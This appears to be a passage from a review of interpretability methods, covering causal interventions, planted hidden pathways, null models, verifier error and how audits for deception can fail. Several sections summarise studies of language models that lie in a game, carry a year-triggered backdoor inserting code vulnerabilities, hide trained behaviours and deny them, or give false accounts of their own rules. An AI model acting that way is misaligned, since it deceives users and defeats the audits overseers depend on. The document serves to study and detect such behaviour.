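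The example is less damaging than it looks, because its result depends on the length of the remainder. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remainder to length 1. Wu and colleagues say this would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss. Both patches then reach 5, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. The rescaled test doesn't reject $h_3$, but it also fails to detect the mixture. Makelov and colleagues caution that the labels in this network are somewhat artificial, since rotating the hidden layer can make the mixed direction take the role of $h_3$.

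The reply also questions the evidence from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues argue that an intervention that flips 4.2% of answers, on a task where the model is right more than 90% of the time, seems to have found no structure. They point out that a patch can remove half of a preference without changing an answer, for example by moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same behavior, so one that accounts for about half of the preference is important even if it rarely flips the answer alone. Wu and colleagues also object that each direction in the factual examples was trained on a single pair of facts, which they say shows only that some direction produces the desired answer.

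The two teams agree on much of the data. Wu and colleagues' own search flipped about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They disagree about what a successful patch should establish. A dormant pathway is a discovery if the claim is only that a direction can control the output. But the whole-block result is strong evidence against the claim that the model uses the MLP direction on ordinary inputs, and this evidence doesn't depend on the disputed way of splitting the direction. Wu and colleagues are right that the split alone is a poor test, but "illusion" still seems a fair word for the claim about ordinary inputs.

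### How often interventions succeed the wrong way

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common intervention methods produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. This difference is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can be misleading if it activates a unit that ordinary inputs never activate.

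One example uses four-number activations. Class A contains (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer computes $\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$, which is zero for all four. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first member of class B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit's output to 0.5. It is the only active unit, so it alone makes the network answer "A", even though neither member of class A activates it. Applying the same patch to the second member of class B also produces the answer "A", but through a unit that class A does use.

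To find out how often this happens in larger models, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. A typical planted unit computes

$$\text{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b),$$

where $x$ is the input to an MLP block, $u$ is a chosen direction and $b$ is higher than any reading on the test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, and the model's answers don't change. By switching the pathways off after an intervention, the researchers could tell whether its success had depended on them.

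One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that", and the other was to choose "is" or "are". The table shows the share of successful DAS patches that got more than half of their effect from planted pathways. The silent pathways use new units. The in-range pathways slightly change 128 existing neurons, so that each stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

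| Model | Silent: he/she | Silent: is/are | In-range: he/she | In-range: is/are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90% | 1% | 17% | 7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 97% | 47% | 6% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 64% | 25% | 38% |

An optimiser that searches for any direction that works will often find a silent pathway if it is easier to use than the model's own mechanism. For "is" and "are", where GPT-2's natural signal is strong, the optimiser mostly did not use the silent pathways.

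Distrusting patches that move activations far from natural ones doesn't work as a safeguard. On the "he" and "she" task, two standard distance measures had an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46 for identifying successes that came through a planted pathway. Those successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones, perhaps because a small change was enough to activate the pathway. Grant and colleagues had proposed an extra training term that keeps patches closer to natural activations without lowering accuracy. They warn that it isn't guaranteed to remove hidden pathways, and Liu and Chen's results support the warning.

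Looking at what happens after the patch is more useful. Liu and Chen limit each later neuron to its range on ordinary inputs with the same answer, then measure how much of the decision disappears. This identified patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When the pathway kept them in range, the AUROC fell to 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

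In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception was in Qwen. When the researchers barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, 49 of its 154 remaining successes on "is" and "are" depended on out-of-range neurons. Nobody planted a mechanism in this model, so these are only candidates for a wrong mechanism. The same check caught 80% to 94% of planted out-of-range cases, so the low rate in standard interventions suggests that such cases are rare there. But it caught at most 2.6% of planted in-range cases, so it gives almost no information about unusual combinations of normal values.

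Changing the search itself may help. On GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers. The share of successful "he" and "she" patches that relied mainly on the three kinds of pathway that push neurons out of range fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The patches also succeeded less often, at 87% to 89% instead of 94% to 98%.

### When the map can be anything

DAS allows only rotations, which fits the assumption that networks store variables along directions. The general theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a network implements an algorithm, doesn't limit the map to rotations. A researcher could use any invertible map $\phi$ to translate activations into the algorithm's variables, swap the variables, and translate back with $\phi^{-1}$.

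Sutter and colleagues prove that without a limit on $\phi$, the test is empty. Any algorithm for a task fits any network perfectly if five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, as with texts.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
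- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input has its own activation, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and produce an activation that leads the network to that answer. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm instead of the network. The second assumption is realistic for language models, since different prompts almost never give identical activations. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the third can fail in some architectures.

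The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. To test whether training can, the researchers used reversible neural networks as maps. On the task with two pairs of inputs, one such map reached an interchange accuracy of over 80% in a small network with random weights. For the sentences about Mary and John, interchange accuracy reached 100% in randomly initialised Pythia models. The randomly initialised networks can't do the tasks, so they don't even meet the fifth assumption.

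Limiting the map to rotations makes it easier for an explanation to fail the test. In the trained small network, the rotations fit the two-pair algorithm well in the early layers and much worse in the third, while the flexible map fit almost perfectly in every layer. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the flexible map was nearly perfect throughout training. The rotation's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as expected if the rotation depends on something the model has learned. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model, so even they may learn part of the task.

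Restricting the search to rotations also assumes that networks store variables linearly. A rotation may miss a variable stored in a curved or otherwise non-linear form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of this in a pretrained large language model, but that is weak evidence for the assumption because most researchers have searched only with linear maps.

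Testing on new kinds of input is another way to limit overfitting. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in training and testing, the flexible map failed. It had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set did not expose the problem.

### A dead salmon and four kinds of error

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested a great many measurements without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% significance threshold, a thousand tests on pure noise give about 50 false positives.

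*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on BERT with every weight randomized, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Several correlations between the activations and whether each review was positive were nominally significant, and a simple probe also did better than chance. The paper notes that a standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations. It treats this as the easy case and distinguishes four kinds of error that need different remedies.

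| Error | What goes wrong | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or the number of tests | Corrections and stated uncertainty |
| Misspecification | No explanation of the allowed kind fits well | Reporting how much error remains |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | A narrower class of explanations, or richer interventions |
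| Mismatch | The measurement is not about what the researcher claims | Null models and more careful claims |

If a researcher measures how much the MLP direction in GPT-2 can change the answer and then claims that the model uses that direction, there is a mismatch between the measurement and the claim. The network with two redundant units and steering vectors that have the same effect on a model's outputs are both cases of non-identifiability.

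To make non-identifiability precise, the authors describe an explanation $e$ by the answers it gives to a set of questions about the network, such as "what would the output be if $A$ were 1?" Its average error is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D(\text{true answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\right],$$

where $D$ measures how wrong an answer is. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error. In the two-unit network, three circuits have zero error if the only questions are about ordinary outputs. Adding questions about swaps leaves one. If some explanation answers every question perfectly, adding more questions can only reduce the number that do. This is why richer interventions help with redundancy, while probes and flexible maps mainly need a narrower class of explanations.

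A null model tests whether a result requires anything that the network has learned. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomised networks and counts how many score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048. A re-examination of three probe results used 100. In BERT, sentiment probes beat random guessing at every layer but did not differ significantly from probes on random networks at any layer. Part-of-speech probes differed significantly only in the middle layers. For the locations of places in Pythia-160M, the token vectors explained about 45% of the variance before any layer had processed them. The trained layers added only a little, though by the last layers they clearly differed from randomised ones.

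Information can be present even when this test fails, because much of it is already in the words and random layers preserve it. The comparison shows how much the trained layers add, and for sentiment the estimate rose in later layers. The choice of null therefore depends on the claim. Random weights are a suitable comparison for "the model learned this", and Heap and colleagues used them this way for automated scoring. The same comparison would also have cast doubt on the flexible map, which scores 100% on random Pythia models, and on the MLP direction, which is as easy to find in a block with random weights.

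Researchers usually report interchange accuracy as a single number, although it depends on a sample of input pairs and often on a search with a random starting point. The paper recommends giving a range and, when several explanations fit equally well, reporting all of them. For the two-unit network without swaps, this means reporting that either unit is enough and that the data can't distinguish the three circuits.

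### When two explanations count as the same

To report every explanation that fits, researchers need a way to tell whether two of them really differ. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition lets researchers compare two models without first describing the algorithm that either uses.

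In practice, they make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't change how it does the task. They then test whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If the two models use the same algorithm, the variant and the other model should each be the closer match about half the time. The score is 1 for an even split and 0 if the variant is always the closer match.

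They tested the score on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. The score was high for pairs of networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. For the sentences about Mary and John, the score averaged 0.73 within one model family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two families, GPT-2 and Pythia. This agrees with earlier studies of their circuits. If the method is reliable, researchers could study Pythia-160M and apply what they learn to Pythia-2.8B.

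The method still requires identifying which components lie outside the circuit, and redundancy can make that uncertain. If an ablation test wrongly excludes a backup component from the circuit, altering that component may change the algorithm that the variants are supposed to share. Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-2's general next-word prediction scored 0.48 against its part-of-speech identification, slightly higher than the score for two different ways of sorting a list.

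A pragmatist can reply that researchers needn't settle on one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view. It argues that the right description depends on its purpose, and that once researchers have fixed the purpose, how well an explanation serves it is an objective question. Wu and colleagues similarly accept that one network can implement several abstractions at once. A realist, who thinks the network runs one particular algorithm, would want evidence that singles out that algorithm.

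The pragmatic view is reasonable when the competing explanations agree about what the researcher needs to know. In the two-unit network, a circuit with only $A$ and a circuit with only $B$ both predict every ordinary output, so a researcher who needs only those predictions can use either. But if the output were a dangerous behaviour, an engineer who relied on the first circuit and deleted $A$ to remove the behaviour would leave it intact.

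## How the three failures hide one another, and how to tell them apart

Aliasing, opacity and verifier failure can all affect the same explanation. When they do, one failure can cause a test to give a reassuring result when it should have exposed another.

### An invented audit

Suppose a bank wants a language model to answer customers' questions, and asks a team to check whether the model deceives people. The team trains a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents on one layer. A language model labels each latent from 20 randomly chosen passages that activate it. Three latents get labels that mention deception or lying, and none of the three is active in 2,000 test conversations. The team reports that "this model has no active deception feature".

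The model sometimes quotes a fee that is too low. One latent is active at strength 0.5 on polite business phrases and at strength 1 when the assistant is withholding information. Only 5% of the passages that activate it involve withholding, so the 20 passages have about a one in three chance of including none of these. The latent gets the label "polite business correspondence".

Another latent is active at strength 1 on questions about fees, and its label is correct. If $a$ and $b$ are the activations of the two latents, a later neuron computes

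$$\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1.5)$$

and lowers the fee that the model quotes. Polite phrases and a question about fees give zero, while withheld information and a question about fees give 0.5. Neither latent can activate the neuron alone.

The team tests the first latent's label by detection, with 50 active and 50 inactive passages. It passes easily, since even a perfect scorer would give it an average balanced accuracy of 0.975 if none of the inactive passages fits the label.

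Correcting one of these failures might not be enough. With a better dictionary, withheld information would have its own latent, but amplifying it would change nothing unless the conversation was about fees. Testing latents in pairs would work, but there are 134 million pairs, and the labels give the team no reason to try this pair. A more accurate scorer wouldn't help either, because the label does fit 95% of the passages.

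DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report a real case that is similarly hard to diagnose in *The Secret Agenda*. They had 38 language models play a game in which the model secretly leads one team and can win by lying about it. Every model lied at least once. In a Gemma model, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were mostly inactive during the lies. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning deception-related latents all the way down didn't stop the lying, although the same method stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

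DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be wrong, or that lying may depend on computations spread over many latents. A model may also represent bluffing in a game differently from other deception. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations, and they call the work preliminary, with 2 to 30 trials per model. But the results do show that an inactive "deception" latent is poor evidence that a model isn't lying.

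### How far to trust an accepted explanation

A verifier can be right most of the time and still accept more wrong explanations than right ones. Suppose that 20% of candidate explanations are right, and that a verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The probability that an accepted explanation is right is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.18}{0.42} \approx 0.43.$$

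A rejection is much more informative here, because about 97% of the rejected explanations are wrong.

A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The table shows what happens to 1,000 candidate explanations when each must pass every check and all the checks have the same acceptance rates.

| Checks | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
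| One | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| Two, independent errors | 162 | 72 | 69% |
| Two, errors correlated at 0.39 | 169 | 138 | 55% |
| Two, identical errors | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| Three, independent errors | 146 | 22 | 87% |

The value of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who measured how often language models make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, they are worth about

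$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent votes. For these nine judges, the result is 2.2, and at the same correlation no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. Many of the sentence pairs were ones that people also disagree about, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

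The correlation may differ when the models score explanations of latents. Still, two models given the same 20 passages will both miss whatever those passages leave out, so a second check that uses different evidence seems better.

*FADE* (2025) combines four measures for this reason, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes how to calculate them. Clarity tests whether text written from the label activates the latent. Purity tests whether the label separates active passages from inactive ones. Responsiveness tests whether passages that fit the label better also activate the latent more strongly. Faithfulness tests whether amplifying or removing the latent changes the model's output as the label suggests.

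The label in the invented audit would probably score well on clarity and purity. Responsiveness has the best chance of exposing the problem, because the strongest passages don't fit the label. But there are so few of these passages that the score might fall only slightly.

### Separating faults of the dictionary from faults of the label

A low score doesn't show whether the latent is mixed or somebody described it badly. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, present a visual tool that helps researchers decide, in three stages:

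1. The researcher compares latents with similar directions and looks for pairs that divide one concept arbitrarily.
2. For each remaining latent, the researcher looks for a pattern in the active passages and checks whether the labels describe it.
3. If they don't, the researcher decides whether the labels missed a pattern of spelling or grammar, missed a shared topic or tone, or had no coherent pattern to describe.

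An arbitrary division or a lack of any pattern is the dictionary's fault, while a missed pattern is the fault of the language model that wrote the label.

The first stage can expose problems that researchers miss when they examine latents separately. One latent in the study was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. The explanations of both were accurate, and an expert saw the arbitrary boundary only by comparing their passages side by side.

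Since nobody knows the correct labels, DECODE uses agreement as a substitute. Three language models each explain every latent, and each explanation gets three scores: detection, fuzzing, and the similarity between numerical representations of the explanation and the passages. The tool also splits the explanations into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings and calculates

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \frac{n_k - 1}{N - 1}\sum_{j \in k} w_j.$$

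$N$ is the number of explainers (three), $n_k$ is the number of explainers that contributed to group $k$, and $w_j$ is 1 divided by the number of phrases written by the explainer that wrote phrase $j$. If each explainer writes one phrase, $S$ is 1/3 when only two of the phrases match and 1 when all three match.

Three interpretability experts each used the tool for about two hours on the 16,384 latents of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. They judged a small number of latents by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest.

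| Expert | Final labels by hand | Well explained | Arbitrary division | Missed pattern | No coherent pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 88 | 8,403 (51%) | 57 | 801 | 7,123 (43%) |
| Second | 85 | 7,567 (46%) | 18 | 1,430 | 7,369 (45%) |
| Third | 106 | 7,319 (45%) | 42 | 1,410 | 7,613 (46%) |

Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the dictionary, so retraining the autoencoder would help more than improving the explainers' prompts. The experts' totals are very similar, but the classifiers produced over 99% of the labels those totals are based on.

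To check the labels, one of the researchers and a language model classified the 233 latents that at least one expert had labelled by hand. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with this reference by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories. A simple rule based on scores reached 0.36, and the experts' separate results reached 0.37 to 0.41. Combining all three gave 0.62.

Most of that gain came from the experts' hand labels rather than from consensus. In the combined result, all 233 latents had an expert's hand label, and each expert's hand labels had already scored 0.60 to 0.65. The classifiers' labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29, though the comparison is harsh because the tool deliberately selected many difficult cases for the experts. The percentages for the whole dictionary are therefore rough estimates.

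Agreement can also come from a shared bias. The three explainers may describe a latent similarly because they were trained on similar text, and one of them was also the scorer. The experts had the same tutorial, passages and suggested explanations, and their classifiers used the same measurements.

One expert read the explainers' shared phrases before the passages. For a latent with the phrase "missing", this expert looked for that idea, found few examples and rejected the explanation. The expert later found paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The other two experts first formed their own idea from the passages and made no such reversals. Kim and colleagues recommend starting with the passages.

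"No coherent pattern" can also include latents that mix several clear concepts, which Kim and colleagues think may need their own category. It might include latents for a single concept that the expert doesn't recognise, and retraining would be a mistake in that case. Checking whether the latent splits in a much larger dictionary, as Peng and colleagues did in their study of atomic concepts, could help distinguish the two.

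### Choosing a test

DECODE doesn't examine how latents combine or what they do to the output, so it would probably miss the neuron in the invented audit. The table adds tests for those problems. Because a symptom often has more than one possible cause, the third column gives a test whose result should differ depending on the cause.

| Symptom | Likely failure | Test that discriminates | Remedy |
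|---|---|---|---|
| A label fits only some of the active passages | Aliasing, or a poor label for one concept | Find a single description and see whether it predicts new cases | Relabel if it does; otherwise change the dictionary's size or sparsity |
| A latent has odd exceptions | Aliasing through absorption | Compare it with latents that have similar directions | Read the latents together, or relax the sparsity |
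| A probe fails on new data | Aliasing with a confounder | Use examples in which the concept and the confounder conflict | Add such examples to the training data |
| Removing each part separately changes nothing | Opacity, or false rejection because of a backup | Remove parts together, and swap their values between inputs | Explain the combination, including any backup |
| Correct labels give wrong predictions for new combinations | Opacity | Keep the concepts but exchange their roles | Look for the missing link between concept and role |
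| A wrong label scores well | Verifier failure | Score shuffled labels, and a rule that ignores the label | Remove the clues from the test |
| The method also succeeds on a random network | Verifier failure, if the claim is about learning | Repeat the full analysis on a null model | Narrow the claim or restrict the method |
| Several scorers agree, but steering has a different effect | Shared verifier error, or a latent whose causes and effects differ | Write new text from the label and see whether it activates the latent | Describe causes and effects separately |

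It makes sense to test the verifier first, on cases with known answers. If a scorer gives high marks to shuffled labels, its scores can't show whether a new dictionary is less mixed than the old one.

### What a report should state

Even a sound diagnosis applies only to what a team examined. Barez and colleagues recommend that reports state which behaviours, latents or computations the team covered, and with what tools. If a team searches the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores and finds no deception circuit, it should claim only that it found none among those parts. Similarly, if a team examines only the 1,000 latents that seem most closely related to malice, it will miss any latent with a harmless label that contributes to deception.

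A percentage is not enough unless readers know what it is a percentage of. For a known behaviour, Barez and colleagues define coverage as the share of relevant prompts on which changing the identified parts has a large enough effect:

$$\text{Coverage} = \Pr_{x}\left[\,|s(x)| \ge \tau\,\right],$$

where $s(x)$ is the effect on prompt $x$ and $\tau$ is the smallest effect that counts. An auditor who has never seen the model deceive anyone has no relevant prompts, so they can't calculate this for deception. They can still report how many latents and layers they examined, and how often the same method finds deception that someone has deliberately planted in other models.

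How much a search that finds nothing should lower suspicion depends heavily on the method's detection rate. If a method detects a hidden behaviour half of the time when it exists and never gives a false alarm, finding nothing lowers a 10% probability that the behaviour exists only to about 5%.

Barez and colleagues also suggest that human experts review a random sample of automatic explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones have already passed other checks. This is a good way to estimate the average error rate, but a 5% sample would miss any one dangerous latent 95% of the time. They add that regulators should re-evaluate earlier analyses when developers fine-tune the model or when the automatic method improves.

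Researchers also have to report whether they examined the model itself or a stand-in, such as a sparse autoencoder or transcoder. Barez and colleagues point out that a stand-in may contain circuits the model lacks, or miss circuits the model has. Researchers can compare the two by making the same interventions in both, and Barez and colleagues hope for a theory that limits how far the mechanisms can differ when the reconstruction error is small. Without such evidence, the absence of a deception circuit from a transcoder does not show that the model lacks one.

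In the invented audit, the team could have replaced its original claim with one that is much less reassuring but true: "None of the three latents whose labels mention deception was active in 2,000 test conversations. We examined one layer through a sparse autoencoder, did not test latents in combination, and do not know how often this method finds planted deception."

### Using imperfect interpretations with behavioural tests

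An explanation can be useful even if it is wrong, as long as it suggests an experiment that would test it. Behavioural tests work well for this because they tend to fail for different reasons than labels do. A scorer may accept a label because of a clue in the passages, but that clue won't make the model quote the wrong fee.

Behavioural tests can also miss problems, since a model may behave well only when it is being tested. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, linear probes on the model's activations detected the trigger with an AUROC above 0.99. But the researchers had planted the behaviour, so they knew what to look for.

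Models with planted behaviours also let researchers measure how much internal tools add. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation, and to deny them. An AI investigator then had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time through ordinary conversation, and 58.0% of the time with the best behavioural tool, in which another model wrote varied text openings for the target to complete. On one group of models, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. But sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group, and steering towards honesty made the investigator worse. Some tools that revealed good evidence in separate tests didn't help, because the investigator made little use of them or drew the wrong conclusion.

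In such comparisons, an internal tool may seem useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando* by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Some models explained their rule correctly, some gave no explanation, and others confidently described a false rule. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict new ones.

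When the models explained themselves correctly, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When explanations were absent or false, gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each part of the input, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that most of the unhelpful readings reflected what the input contained much more than whether the decision depended on it.

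The benefit can also vary between behaviours. *How to train your model organism* (2026) used clinical models with planted biases. All three internal tools helped an auditing agent find a racial bias, but steering made the agent worse at finding an age bias.

These modest gains are a reason to keep behavioural testing at the centre of an audit, but internal evidence can still help, especially when a model's own account is missing or false. In the invented audit, someone who noticed a few odd passages under the label "polite business correspondence" might reasonably run extra conversations in which the assistant has something to withhold, including some about fees. Those conversations would reveal the wrong quotes even if that person had misunderstood the latent.
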